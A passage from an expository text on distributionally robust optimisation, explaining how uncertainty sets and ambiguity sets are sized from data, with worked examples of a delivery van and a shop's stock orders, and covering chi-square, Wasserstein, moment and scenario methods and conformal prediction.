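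For this reason, we should be suspicious of very small failure probabilities. With a radius of 7.44, the bound on the failure probability is below one in a trillion. Ben-Tal and colleagues call such a ball practically as reliable as the box, but add in a footnote that this assumes the noise model can be trusted at probabilities that small. It rarely can be, because the chance that the errors share an unnoticed cause is likely to be far greater than one in a trillion.

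Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet also proved a bound that does not need independence. It replaces W with the sum of the |w_j|, which is the value W would have if all the errors acted as one:

P(S > t) ≤ exp(−t² / (2 × (|w₁| + … + |w_L|)²)).

The radius of a ball then has to grow by a factor of √L to keep the same guarantee. For the van, that means a radius of 30.3 and a slack of 303 kg, which is no use to the owner because 100 kg already covers every possible error. When errors are bounded by 1, the new bound requires less slack than the box only if the planner accepts a failure probability above 61%. The bound is more useful for errors with no fixed limit, such as normal ones, where no finite slack gives certainty. If 100 normal errors with variance 1 were perfectly correlated, the owner would need 233 kg of slack for a 1% chance of failure, so 303 kg is only about 30% more than necessary.

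It is often better to describe the dependence. *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* (2025) notes that the guarantees for the classical sets assume independence, and proposes sets that account for how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Gorissen and colleagues describe factor models, which express many uncertain quantities through a few underlying ones. In the van, up to 0.1 kg of each label's error might come from the scale, and up to 0.9 kg from causes that are independent across crates. The owner can allow for the scale's full effect, which is 10 kg over 100 crates, and use the ball for the rest, which needs 3.03 × 9, or about 27 kg, for a total of 37 kg. If the scale could account for 0.5 kg of each error, the total would be 65 kg. Both totals are well below the 100 kg of the box, but the owner has to know how much of the error the crates share.

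## Building a set from data so that it contains the truth

The owner could reweigh some past deliveries and estimate how much of the error the crates share. Such data can replace many assumptions about the noise, but the sample is limited, so the set has to allow for sampling error. The usual aim is a set that contains the truth with high probability, such as 95%.

### Keeping what a test would not reject

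A statistical test compares a proposed distribution with the data and rejects it if the two differ by more than chance would easily explain. The test's designer sets the rejection threshold so that the test rejects the true distribution with probability at most α, often 5%. To build an ambiguity set, the planner applies the test to every possible distribution and keeps those the test does not reject. Statisticians call this set a confidence region. When α is 5%, the test rejects the true distribution in at most 5% of samples, so the region contains it in at least 95% of them.

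Suppose the shop's records cover 40 months, 10 with demand of 80, 20 with 100 and 10 with 120. Pearson's chi-square test computes

N × [ (p₁ − p̂₁)²/p₁ + … + (p_k − p̂_k)²/p_k ],

where N is the number of records, p the proposed probabilities and p̂ the recorded frequencies. With three outcomes, this number exceeds 5.99 about 5% of the time when p is the true distribution. Probabilities of 15%, 50% and 35% give 3.8, so they stay in the set. Probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40% give 11.3, so they drop out. Nobody has to test the candidates one by one, because the inequality itself describes the set and the optimisation can use it directly.

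Bertsimas and colleagues point out that, conversely, any method that produces a set of distributions with 95% coverage amounts to a test with a 5% error rate. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* treats a Wasserstein ball this way, with the distance from the records as the test statistic and the radius as the threshold. The link is useful because statisticians have long experience of which tests work well in which settings, including those where a test's assumptions do not quite hold.

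### From distributions to values

A constraint like the van's weight limit needs a set of values, but a confidence region is a set of distributions. Bertsimas and colleagues use the region to build a set of values in three steps. In the first, the planner picks α, the acceptable chance that the sample is misleading, and ε, the acceptable chance of breaking the constraint.

1. Build a confidence region with coverage of at least 1−α.
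2. For each list of weights v on the uncertain quantities u, find a number g(v) that the weighted sum v·u stays at or below with probability at least 1−ε, under every distribution in the region.
3. Let the uncertainty set U contain every u for which v·u ≤ g(v) for all v.

In step 2, g must be convex, and doubling the weights must double g. The largest value of v·u over U is then g(v). So if a decision keeps v·u at or below a limit t for every u in U, then g(v) ≤ t. If the region contains the true distribution, v·u is also at or below t with probability at least 1−ε under that distribution. The guarantee extends to any constraint that is concave in the uncertain quantities, and it holds with probability at least 1−α over the sample.

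One of their sets can be worked out by hand. Suppose demand can take any value up to some limit, and the shop wants enough shelf space to meet demand in at least 90% of months. Call the smallest such amount of space the 90% level. The chance that all 40 recorded demands fall below the true 90% level is at most 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5%. So a test that rejects every distribution whose 90% level is above the highest recorded demand rejects the true distribution at most 1.5% of the time. The highest recorded demand becomes the upper end of the set, whatever the shape of the distribution.

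For several products, the method builds an interval for each, so the set is a box. It gives each product an equal share of ε and divides α among the upper and lower ends of all the intervals. With α at 5% and ε at 10%, one product needs 36 records, and ten products need 597. With fewer records, the set has to extend to the limits of possible demand.

Bertsimas and colleagues compared their sets on a simulated market of ten independent assets, and a box did badly. Every asset had an average return of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, but the higher-numbered ones had a small chance of a very large loss. The investor had 500 past returns, set α and ε to 10%, and wanted the highest return that the portfolio would reach at least 90% of the time. With the box, the investor saw no benefit in diversifying and put everything into the first asset, which gave −1.095% on this measure. A set based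 on the sample means and covariances led to nearly equal holdings and an average of −0.397% over 100 repetitions. A set based on a test of the whole joint distribution gave −0.411%, and a rival method without uncertainty sets gave −0.539%.

The bounds were well below the portfolios' true performance. In one sample, the set based on means and covariances gave a bound of −1.125%, while the portfolio's true figure was −0.416%. Removing returns outside the known possible range shrank this set without invalidating the guarantee, but the new portfolio put everything into the first asset, as the box's portfolio had. A smaller set improves the bound but can lead to a worse decision.

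Building several sets and keeping the one with the best bound is also risky. That set may have the best bound only because of chance variation in the sample, and the probability that its guarantee fails can then be much larger than α.

The second application was a queue in which the tenth customer's wait is the largest of several sums of service times and gaps between arrivals. Each sum needs its own share of the permitted risk. With 10,000 records, equal shares gave an average upper bound of 34.6 on the median wait. Choosing the shares to minimize the bound reduced it to 25.8, and a further refinement reduced it to 14.4. A classical formula with estimates from the same amount of data gave 55.1. Choosing the shares after seeing the data, which would normally void the guarantee, is safe here because the confidence region does not depend on the risk level ε. If the region contains the truth,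 the sets for all values of ε are valid at once.

### Divergence balls over a list of outcomes

When the planner can list all k possible outcomes, a divergence ball around the recorded frequencies is a natural confidence region. It contains every p for which

p̂₁ φ(p₁/p̂₁) + … + p̂_k φ(p_k/p̂_k) ≤ φ″(1)/(2N) × χ².

The convex function φ, with φ(1) = 0, defines the divergence, and φ″(1) is its second derivative at 1. The number χ² is the 1−α quantile of the chi-square distribution with k−1 degrees of freedom. One degree is lost because the k probabilities sum to 1, so the first k−1 determine the last. Lam explains that the probability that this ball contains the true distribution approaches 1−α as the number of records grows.

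With φ(x) = (x−1)², the radius for the shop is 5.99/40, or about 0.15. An order of 120 costs 20 on average in the records, with a variance of 200, and its worst expected cost over the ball is

20 + √(0.15 × 200) ≈ 25.5.

With 4,000 months of records in the same proportions, the figure would be 20.5. The allowance for sampling error is proportional to 1/√N, so it is ten times smaller with a hundred times as much data. The ball is larger when there are more possible outcomes. At 95% coverage, χ² is about 6 for three outcomes, 30 for twenty and 123 for a hundred.

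The formula assumes that the records are independent draws from the distribution that will apply in future. If demand instead changes only every four months, the 40 records contain only ten independent observations, and a radius calculated for 40 is too small by a factor of four. Coverage then falls from 95% to about 53%, and the owner could not detect this from the formula.

The list of outcomes also has to be finite and known. A continuous distribution lies outside any Kullback–Leibler ball around the records, however many records there are. Divergences that allow new outcomes do not help, because any continuous distribution is at the greatest possible distance from a finite list of recorded values. The owner can group demand into bands, such as 80 to 90 and 90 to 100, and build a ball for the probabilities of the bands. But the owner then does not know where demand falls within each band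 and has to assume the worst value there. Narrower bands reduce this loss but increase k. The owner can also smooth the records into a continuous density, but Lam describes this as statistically challenging and avoids it with his smaller, zero-coverage sets.

With few records, the chi-square radius can be too small even when every assumption holds. For ten tosses of a fair coin, the usual radius for a Kullback–Leibler ball with 95% coverage is 3.84/20, or 0.192. If the tosses give between three and seven heads, the ball contains the fair coin. With two or eight heads, the distance is 0.193 and the ball just misses it. Two or fewer heads, or eight or more, occur with probability 112/1,024, so the ball misses the truth 11% of the time. Raising the radius to 0.193 reduces this to 2%.

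Balsubramani (2026), in *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events*, carries out the same calculation for more outcomes. For a given true distribution p, the probability of a miss is the sum of

N!/(n₁! … n_k!) × p₁^n₁ … p_k^n_k

over all tables of counts n₁, …, n_k whose frequencies are further from p than the radius. With four or five equally likely outcomes and 10 records, the usual radius for 95% coverage achieves 92%. With 80 records, the coverage is within one percent of the exact figure.

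A more cautious radius guarantees the coverage at every sample size:

(ln(1/α) + k ln(N+1)) / N.

For the shop this is 0.353, compared with 0.075 from the chi-square formula. Balsubramani found that the cautious radius was 2.5 to 5.5 times as large as necessary and gave coverage of at least 99.99%. The exact calculation gives a radius between the cautious and chi-square values, but it requires the true distribution, which the planner does not have. The planner can instead repeat the calculation for a range of plausible distributions and use the largest radius.

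Balsubramani also shows what the misses have in common. Let ω be the distribution of a typical record in the samples where the ball misses the truth. Then

−ln(probability of a miss) = N × D(ω, p) + dependence,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ω from p, and the last term measures how strongly the records depend on one another within those samples. If all outcomes are equally likely, D is zero, because samples with too many low demands balance samples with too many high ones. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the dependence term still accounts for 88% of the total at 10 records and 99.9% at 80. The misses therefore come from many directions, and moving the centre of the ball would do little to prevent them.

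### Moment sets

A moment set avoids the list of outcomes altogether. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye proposed one in 2010 that allows for errors in the sample mean μ̂ and the sample covariance Σ̂. In the version that Bertsimas and colleagues present, it contains every distribution P on a known range for which

(m − μ̂)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (m − μ̂) ≤ γ₁ and E_P[(u − μ̂)(u − μ̂)ᵀ] ≤ γ₂ Σ̂,

where m is the mean of u under P. For a single quantity, these conditions are easier to read. The mean must be within √γ₁ sample standard deviations of the sample mean, and the average squared distance from the sample mean must be at most γ₂ times the sample variance.

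The two limits depend on the number of quantities d and on R, the greatest distance that an outcome can lie from the true mean, measured in true standard deviations:

- γ₁ = b/(1−a−b) and γ₂ = (1+b)/(1−a−b);
- a = (R²/√N) × (√(1 − d/R⁴) + √ln(4/α));
- b = (R²/N) × (2 + √(2 ln(2/α)))².

The formulas apply only if a + b is less than 1. In the shop, demand is always within 20 units of its mean of 100, and the standard deviation is about 14, so R² is 2. At 95% coverage, the owner needs at least 106 months of records to get a set from the formulas. With 1,000 months, the mean may be up to 3.4 units from the sample mean, and γ₂ is 1.36.

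As R increases, the requirements grow quickly. Bertsimas and colleagues drew pairs of values from a normal distribution truncated 9.2 units from its centre, and asked for 90% coverage. The formulas did not apply even with 50,000 observations. With 100,000, γ₂ was still 5.04, which allows a variance about five times the sample variance.

They recommend calculating the limits with the bootstrap instead. A computer draws many new samples from the recorded values, with replacement, and measures how far each sample's mean and covariance are from those of the original. A limit that 90% of the new samples fall within replaces the theoretical one. With only 100 observations, this gave a γ₂ of 1.45. However, the coverage is only approximate, and the theory supports it only for large samples.

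The bootstrap also cannot allow for events that are missing from the records. Suppose demand jumps to 1,000 in one month out of every thousand. These jumps raise the true variance from 200 to about 1,000, but 40 months of records have a 96% chance of including none of them. In that case, resampling the records never produces a demand of 1,000. The theoretical formulas allow for such jumps, but only if the owner already knows that R is large. For a quantity with no limit on its size, the version above gives no guarantee.

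### Wasserstein balls and the number of dimensions

Unlike a divergence ball, a Wasserstein ball around the records can contain a continuous distribution. In *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn rely on a light-tail condition to obtain a radius with guaranteed coverage. As Guo restates the condition, the average of exp(‖u‖^a) must be finite for some a > 1, where ‖u‖ is the size of the outcome, so very large outcomes must be extremely rare. Bounded quantities and normally distributed quantities both meet the condition.

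Let m be the number of uncertain quantities, or dimensions, and β the permitted chance of a miss. Once N is at least ln(c₁/β)/c₂, the radius is

( ln(c₁/β) / (c₂N) )^(1/max(m, 2)).

The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on m and on the tails of the true distribution. For smaller samples, the exponent is 1/a instead.

With one uncertain quantity and N data points, the radius shrinks like 1/√N, so halving it takes four times the data. With m uncertain quantities, where m is more than two, the radius shrinks like N^(−1/m), so halving it takes 2^m times the data. A shop with ten products and 40 months of records would need 1,024 times as much data to halve the radius, which is 40,960 months, or more than 3,400 years.

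A fixed number of points spreads out as dimensions are added. A thousand points on a line can lie a thousandth of its length apart. In a ten-dimensional cube, a thousand points are only about enough for a grid with two positions along each side, so most of the cube is far from any of them. Turning the records into a distribution that fills the cube requires moving probability across those gaps, and a ball around the records must be large enough to allow this if it is to contain such a distribution. A better proof could improve the constants, but it could not make the ball much smaller.

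The formula also requires c₁ and c₂, which the planner rarely knows because they depend on the tails of the true distribution. Guo adds that the radius depends on the data only through their number, so erratic and regular samples of the same size get the same radius. If the tails are heavier than the condition allows, the exponential bound behind the formula no longer applies. In the extreme case, where the distribution has no finite mean, no Wasserstein ball around the records contains it, because its distance from them is infinite.

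Centring the ball on a predicted distribution instead of on the records can reduce the radius it needs. Guo proves that if the prediction is never further from the truth than the records are, the smallest radius with a given coverage is no larger for a ball around the prediction. Planners usually represent a prediction by a limited number of scenarios, and the radius must then cover both the prediction error and the error from using so few scenarios. They still have to estimate these errors, for example by conformal calibration, which sets the radius from the errors of past predictions.

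### When the distribution depends on the context

Predictions matter most when the planner knows something about the coming period, such as the weather or whether it is a market day. The set must then contain the distribution for that context. If the forecasting model is systematically wrong in that context, the set needs a minimum radius to cover the error, and more data of the same kind will not reduce that minimum.

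For example, suppose a model predicts that demand on market days is spread evenly between 80 and 120. In fact, the chance that demand is at or below y is ((y − 80)/40)², so high demand is more common than the model predicts. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is about 6.7, so a ball around the forecast must have at least that radius to contain the true distribution.

Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, correct the whole set instead of enlarging it. They keep the forecasting model fixed and use data that played no part in fitting it. For each past outcome, they calculate the probability that the model gave to outcomes at or below it. If the model is right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every context. A second model estimates G(u), the share that actually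 falls at or below each level u in the given context. Writing F for the model's own cumulative distribution, the corrected position of an outcome y is

T(y) = F⁻¹( G⁻¹( F(y) ) ).

On market days, the forecast median is 100, so F(100) = 0.5. Only a quarter of real demands fall below 100, so G(0.5) = 0.25, which fits G(u) = u². The inverse of G maps 0.5 to 0.707, and the forecast's 0.707 quantile is 108.3, the true median. The method moves every outcome this way, for every distribution in the ball. The result is another ball, with a corrected centre and a new measure of distance, so the set extends further where the correction spreads outcomes out. If G is exactly right, the new centre is the true distribution.

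In practice G is an estimate, and the radius has to cover its error. The guarantee requires a single bounded outcome, independent calibration data and a known limit on the estimate's error in the context at hand. The last requirement is demanding because some contexts may have few records. No method can guarantee coverage in every context without further assumptions, and this one assumes that the planner can learn G well enough in each. In tests on synthetic data and on planning for power outages, Zhou and colleagues report lower regret than with Wasserstein balls around either the original or a retrained model. The gains were largest where retraining could not remove the model's errors.

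### Decisions in sequence

Many decisions affect the situation in which the next one is made. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process. In each period, the system's current state and the planner's chosen action determine the cost and the probabilities of the next state. When these probabilities are unknown, a common robust version of the model gives each pair of state and action its own ambiguity set.

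The usual argument gives a valid bound on the total cost only if all the sets contain their true distributions at the same time. A shop with 100 possible stock levels and 10 possible orders has 1,000 sets. If each had 95% coverage, we would expect about 50 of them to miss. To get all of them right with 95% probability, the owner can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, so that each needs 99.995% coverage. With three possible next states, this raises the chi-square threshold from 5.99 to 19.8, which makes the radius 3.3 times as large.

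Dividing the data is often a bigger problem than dividing the 5%. If the shop has records of 40,000 periods, each combination has 40 on average, but the owner may have tried some orders rarely or never. If a combination has no records, its set has to include every possible distribution, because no data can rule any out.

In *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, Ramani (2026) studies problems in which this division is unnecessary. For example, the owner knows that tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus the order minus demand, so only demand is uncertain. If demand has the same distribution at every stock level, one ambiguity set built from all 40,000 records can be used for every state and action. If that set contains the true distribution, the robust bound holds from every starting state.

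Ramani proves that the bound holds with high probability for finite samples when the distance satisfies a concentration inequality, which limits how often the recorded distribution is far from the true one. A planner who treats the recorded distribution as exact has no such guarantee. Ramani gives an example in which, at every sample size, the predicted cost is not an upper bound on the true cost at any confidence level above a certain threshold.

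Pooling the records is valid only if demand is the same in every state. If full shelves attract more customers, the single set is misspecified, and more records will not correct it. A change in demand after the data were collected causes a similar problem. Part of Ramani's bound on the resulting loss typically vanishes as the sample grows, but the rest depends on the mismatch between the old and new distributions and remains however many old records the shop has.

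## Valid guarantees from sets that miss the truth

To contain the true distribution, a set must allow for every way the records might misrepresent it. But a planner assessing one decision only needs to bound that decision's expected cost, which many errors in the records don't affect.

Suppose the shop's true demand is 80 in a quarter of months, 100 in half and 120 in the rest. An order of 120 then costs 20 on average. A sample of 40 months might contain 15 months of 80, 10 of 100 and 15 of 120. Pearson's test rejects the true distribution, with a statistic of 10 against a threshold of 5.99, so a set built from the test excludes it. But the average cost in the records is still 20, because the extra months of low and high demand cancel out. The set contains the recorded distribution, so the highest expected cost over the set is at least 20 and is a valid bound.

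### Sizing a ball for one number

Lam's stock-ordering simulation, described earlier, shows how much a planner can benefit from ignoring harmless errors. Demand followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 20, cut off at 50 and rounded to k evenly spaced levels. The uncertainty set was a Kullback–Leibler ball around 30 records, sized for 95% coverage. The resulting range of expected costs for an order of 30 units contained the true expected cost in 99.6% to 100% of the 1,000 repetitions.

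The radius of that ball is the usual chi-square quantile with k−1 degrees of freedom, divided by twice the number of records. Lam instead used one degree of freedom because the expected cost is a single number. With ten levels of demand, this reduced the radius from 16.9/60 = 0.282 to 3.84/60 = 0.064. The range then contained the true cost about 95% of the time, as the textbook confidence interval did.

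The shop has only three levels of demand, so it gains less. With the original 40 months of records and the divergence ball from the previous section, the worst expected cost of ordering 120 was 25.5. With one degree of freedom it is

20 + √(3.84/40 × 200) ≈ 24.4.

This is also the upper end of the textbook 95% interval, 20 + 1.96 × √(200/40). If demand had a hundred levels, the chi-square quantile for the covering ball would be 123 instead of 3.84, and the allowance for sampling error would be 5.7 times as large.

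### Why a ball with zero coverage works

The explanation comes from empirical likelihood, a method that the statistician Art Owen introduced in 1988. To test whether the expected cost could be μ, we look at all the ways of reweighting the n records that give an average cost of μ, and find the one that makes the records most probable. Its likelihood, relative to that of equal weights, is

R(μ) = max of (n w₁) × (n w₂) × … × (n w_n),

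where the weights w₁, …, w_n are non-negative and add up to 1. If μ is the true expected cost, −2 ln R(μ) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom when n is large. The test therefore rejects any μ for which −2 ln R(μ) exceeds 3.84.

The most plausible reweighting that gives the order of 120 an expected cost of 24 puts 37% of the probability on demand of 80, 46% on 100 and 17% on 120. The statistic is 3.2, so the test does not reject an expected cost of 24. For an expected cost of 25, the statistic is 5.0, and the test rejects it.

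The weights for which −2 ln of the product is at most 3.84 form a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 3.84/(2n). A cost passes the test exactly when some set of weights in this ball produces it, so the lowest and highest expected costs over the ball are the ends of a confidence interval. The argument does not require the ball to contain the true distribution.

With ten possible outcomes and a large sample, the smaller ball contains the true distribution only about 8% of the time, and it never does if demand is continuous. Lam repeated the simulation with continuous demand, and the range contained the true cost in 91.9% of samples of 20 records and 94.5% of samples of 50. Coverage fell short in the smaller samples because the chi-square approximation needs enough data.

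### When the planner chooses after seeing the data

These figures apply to an order the planner fixed in advance. A planner who chooses after seeing the data needs valid bounds for all available orders at once. Lam tested this with 20 order quantities and continuous demand. With one degree of freedom, all 20 upper bounds held in only 84% to 90% of samples.

The remedy is a threshold larger than 3.84. In large samples, the estimation error for each order, measured in standard errors, is approximately normal. The errors for similar orders are strongly correlated because they come from the same records. Lam estimates these correlations and uses them to set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the largest squared error. With this threshold, all 20 upper bounds held in 94% to 97% of samples.

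The new threshold depends on how different the decisions are. If their errors were perfectly correlated, 3.84 would still be enough. Twenty decisions with independent errors would need 9.1. If the available decisions could produce every possible pattern of costs over the k outcomes, the threshold would rise to the quantile with k−1 degrees of freedom, and the planner would need the covering ball again. The threshold can be lower because real planners choose among a limited range of decisions. The proof also requires that costs do not change too erratically from one decision to the next.

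### A radius for the best decision

*Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (2021) calls the usual coverage rule pessimistic because that rule ignores the cost function. In *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* (2016), Blanchet, Kang and Murthy worked out the rule mentioned earlier, which requires only that the ball contain at least one distribution for which the truly best decision is optimal.

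The profile function R(x) is the shortest Wasserstein distance from the records to a distribution under which decision x is optimal. If x* is the truly best decision, the ball meets the condition exactly when its radius is at least R(x*). *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) explains that the best radius therefore comes from the 1−α quantile of R(x*), where α is the acceptable chance of failure.

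For example, suppose the owner wants a forecast of demand with the smallest average squared error. The best forecast is the mean, so a forecast of 100 is optimal under any distribution with a mean of 100. If the records have a mean of 97, raising every recorded demand by 3 gives such a distribution, and no smaller change does. R is therefore the gap between the recorded mean and the true one. With 40 months of records and a standard deviation of 14, R is below about 4.4 in 95% of samples.

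For ten products with independent demands, the figure is about 9.6. Halving it takes four times as much data, or 160 months in total, while a ball that has to contain the joint distribution would need 40,960 months.

The method resembles empirical likelihood, with transport effort in place of likelihood. It also relies on large samples, because the planner has to approximate a quantile that depends on the unknown true distribution. In some regression problems, the radius is also the strength of the penalty on large coefficients, so Blanchet and colleagues suggest using the method to set the penalty instead of cross-validation, which can take a lot of computation. However, the guarantee is about finding the best decision, so a planner who needs a limit on cost has to get it another way.

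### The least conservative bound

*From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2017) studies rules that predict the cost of each decision from the recorded distribution. It calls the result a disappointment when the true cost is higher than the prediction. Among rules whose probability of disappointment falls at least as fast as e^(−rN) as the number of records N grows, whatever the true distribution, it looks for the one with the lowest predictions.

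The best rule predicts the highest expected cost over all distributions P with D(P̂, P) ≤ r, where P̂ is the recorded distribution and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a rule predicts a lower cost for even one P̂, its probability of disappointment falls more slowly.

Suppose there are finitely many possible outcomes and the true distribution is P. The records are then close to P̂ with probability roughly e^(−N × D(P̂, P)). The ball excludes P only when D(P̂, P) is above r, which happens with probability at most about e^(−rN). Now suppose that, for some P̂, another rule predicts a cost below the worst-case expected cost over the ball. Then the ball contains a distribution Q, with D(P̂, Q) below r, whose expected cost is higher than the rule's prediction. If Q is the true distribution, records close to P̂ occur with probability about e^(−N × D(P̂, Q)), which is larger than e^(−rN),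 and whenever they do, the rule's prediction is too low.

The best ball therefore contains the true distribution about as reliably as its bound holds. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Van Parys and Lam, 2023) proved that, with finitely many outcomes, this ball is also the smallest closed convex ambiguity set whose bounds hold for all decisions at the required rate.

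This result is consistent with the savings from using one degree of freedom because the two concern different levels of reliability. In the simulation, the target stays at 95% and the ball shrinks as records accumulate, whereas here the radius stays at r and the probability of failure shrinks. The advantage of covering one cost instead of the whole distribution fades as the planner demands more reliability. With ten outcomes, the chi-square thresholds at 95% are 16.9 for the distribution and 3.84 for one cost, a ratio of 4.4. If the acceptable chance of failure is one in a million, they are 44.8 and 23.9, a ratio of 1.9.

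The optimality result compares only the exponents and ignores factors that change more slowly, which can be large in small samples. For the shop's 40 months, setting e^(−rN) to 5% gives r = 0.075, but the radius that guarantees 95% coverage at every sample size was 0.353.

Continuous outcomes cause another difficulty. Liu and colleagues constructed a problem with a continuous cost function in which the plain Kullback–Leibler ball does not give valid bounds for all decisions at the required rate. They fix this by letting the recorded distribution move a small Wasserstein distance before they apply the divergence. The enlarged set can include continuous distributions. If the outcomes are bounded, its bounds hold for all decisions at the required rate with very few conditions on the cost function.

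### Protecting against sampled cases only

Scenario optimisation uses an even simpler set, a list of N sampled cases u₁, …, u_N. The planner solves

min over x of cost(x), subject to f(x, u_i) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

If the uncertain quantity is continuous, the next case will almost certainly not be on the list of sampled cases, so the set has zero coverage. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) sets out conditions under which the method still gives a guarantee: the cases are independent draws from one distribution, the problem is convex in the decision for each case, and the sampled problem always has a unique solution.

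Let V be the probability that a new case breaks the constraint under the chosen decision. Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 that, with d decision variables,

P(V > ε) ≤ sum from i = 0 to d−1 of [ N! / (i! (N−i)!) ] × ε^i × (1−ε)^(N−i).

The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than d successes in N independent trials, each succeeding with probability ε. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) distinguishes two levels of probability. The sampled cases determine which decision the planner takes, and the new case determines whether that decision satisfies the constraint.

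The proof depends on what *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) and other work in this field call support constraints. These are the cases whose removal would change the solution, and a convex problem with d variables has at most d of them. When a new case is added to the original N, the decision based on those N can fail on it only if it is a support constraint in the larger problem. Since each of the N+1 cases is equally likely to be the new one, the probability of this is at most d/(N+1). This limits the average of V, and the full formula also limits how often V is large.

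With one variable, the formula reduces to (1−ε)^N. The owner who sets aside enough shelf space for the highest of 40 recorded demands is solving a scenario problem with one variable and N = 40. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives 0.9⁴⁰, which is the same 1.5% as before.

Suppose the owner wants the smallest total shelf space that meets demand for all ten products together in at least 90% of months. By the formula, 154 records are enough for 95% confidence, while the box in the previous section needs 597. With 597 records, both methods set aside the highest recorded demand for each product. The box needs more data because its guarantee also covers other constraints on the same demands.

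The number of cases required depends on the number of decision variables, not the number of uncertain quantities. A problem with 100 decision variables would need about 1,160 cases for the same guarantee. The formula gives no limit on how badly a new case might break the constraint. If the cases come from a simulation, the guarantee applies to the simulated distribution, which may differ from the real one.

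### Measuring distance by cost

Another way to avoid unnecessary protection is to change what counts as a large error. Suppose the shop sells umbrellas and sunscreen, and demand for each is either 80 or 120 with equal probability. The two demands are always equal in one distribution and always different in another. The Wasserstein distance between these distributions is 40, because one of the two demands has to move by 40 units in every case. But the total cost is the sum of the two products' costs, so its expected value is the same under both distributions, whatever the owner orders.

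Fang and colleagues use a similar example and add the opposite problem, that two distributions close in Wasserstein distance can have very different expected costs if errors in one product's demand are very expensive. Their ambiguity set limits errors in expected costs rather than Wasserstein distance, so it includes many distributions that look nothing like the records but are no more costly.

The radius this set needs to contain the true distribution with high probability shrinks roughly like 1/√N, however many quantities are uncertain. The proof first limits how much the data understate the expected cost of a single fixed decision. It then applies this limit to a fine grid of decisions, relying on costs changing little between neighbouring grid points. This step adds a term that grows with the number of decision variables. The argument works for heavier-tailed costs than the usual Wasserstein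 radius allows, and for records that depend on one another as in a Markov chain. However, the planner has to know how heavy the tails are or how strong this dependence is to calculate the radius.

In a stock-ordering test with three products, the method had a lower average cost on new data than both the nominal solution and a Wasserstein method for all four types of demand that Fang and colleagues tried. For one of these types, its advantage grew as they increased the number of products from one to five. They chose each radius by testing several values on held-out data, so the results show that the set can produce good decisions, but not whether the theoretical radius is small enough to be useful.

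### Universal or task-specific guarantees

Guo calls a radius "universal" if it achieves coverage and "task-specific" if it only makes the bound valid. In 4,000 simulated portfolio problems with five assets, a ball around the records had an average radius of 0.029 and never contained the true distribution. A calibrated ball around a predicted distribution had an average radius of 0.138 and contained the true distribution in 95.3% of problems. The bound held in every problem for both balls, and their average regret was almost identical. The containment figures are rough because they rely on an approximate distance whose calculation often failed to converge, but the larger ball's coverage seems to have brought no benefit for this task. Since the target was 95% and the bound always held, even the smaller ball was probably larger than necessary.

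Coverage matters when the task changes. Suppose the owner sizes a ball to bound the cost of one order and later asks how often demand could exceed 120. None of the recorded demands is above 120, so the worst-case frequency over the ball is zero.

Different users may also share one dataset. If 20 departments each size a ball for their own costs, each bound can fail in 5% of samples. The chance that at least one fails could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, depending on how their errors are related. If they all use a single uncertainty set with 95% coverage, all 20 bounds hold together in at least 95% of samples.

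Many of the smaller sets also depend on large-sample approximations, which can fail badly when rare events matter. Suppose demand jumps to 2,000 in one month in a thousand. The true expected cost of ordering 120 is then about 27.5. Most 40-month samples miss the jump, and the one-degree-of-freedom bound from the shop's usual records is still 24.4, below the true cost. Scenario optimisation avoids this weakness because its formula holds for any sample size, but it limits only how often a constraint fails. No task-specific guarantee holds after a shift in the population unless the planner has allowed for one, and the same is true of a covering set sized only for sampling error.

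The choice between the two kinds of guarantee depends mainly on how much covering the whole distribution would raise the bound and how many records it would need. With three possible demands, coverage raises the shop's bound from 24.4 to 25.5, a small increase for a set that the owner can reuse for any cost that depends on those demands. With ten continuous demands and no further assumptions, a useful Wasserstein ball with guaranteed coverage would need more records than any shop will have. A task-specific set is then more realistic, provided the owner settles the costs and the available decisions before calculating the set's size.

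## Calibrating sets around predictions, for coverage or for good decisions

A planner who makes regular forecasts can also use the errors of past forecasts to set the size of an uncertainty set. Conformal prediction, which Alexander Gammerman and colleagues introduced in 1998, does this and guarantees coverage for any forecasting method and any distribution of errors, even with few records. The set is meant to contain the next outcome, such as next month's demand, rather than the distribution that outcome is drawn from.

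### From past errors to an interval

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Divide the past cases into two groups and fit the forecasting model on the first group only.
2. Forecast each of the n cases in the second group, and give each one a score that measures how wrong the forecast was. For a single quantity, the usual score is the absolute error.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up, and α is the permitted chance of a miss. Call this score s.
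4. For the next case, include every outcome whose score would be at most s. With absolute errors, this is the interval from s below the forecast to s above it.

Suppose the shop's owner holds out nine months, and the forecasts for them were wrong by 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 14 and 20 units. For 80% coverage, k is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so s is the eighth smallest error, 14. If the forecast for next month is 104, the interval runs from 90 to 118.

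The proof uses only the rank of the next error. If the nine old errors and the next one are exchangeable, and no two are equal, the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 10 (largest). It is at most 14 exactly when it is among the eight smallest of the ten, which has probability 8/10. In general, the coverage is k/(n+1), which is at least 1−α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n+1). Ties can only raise the coverage.

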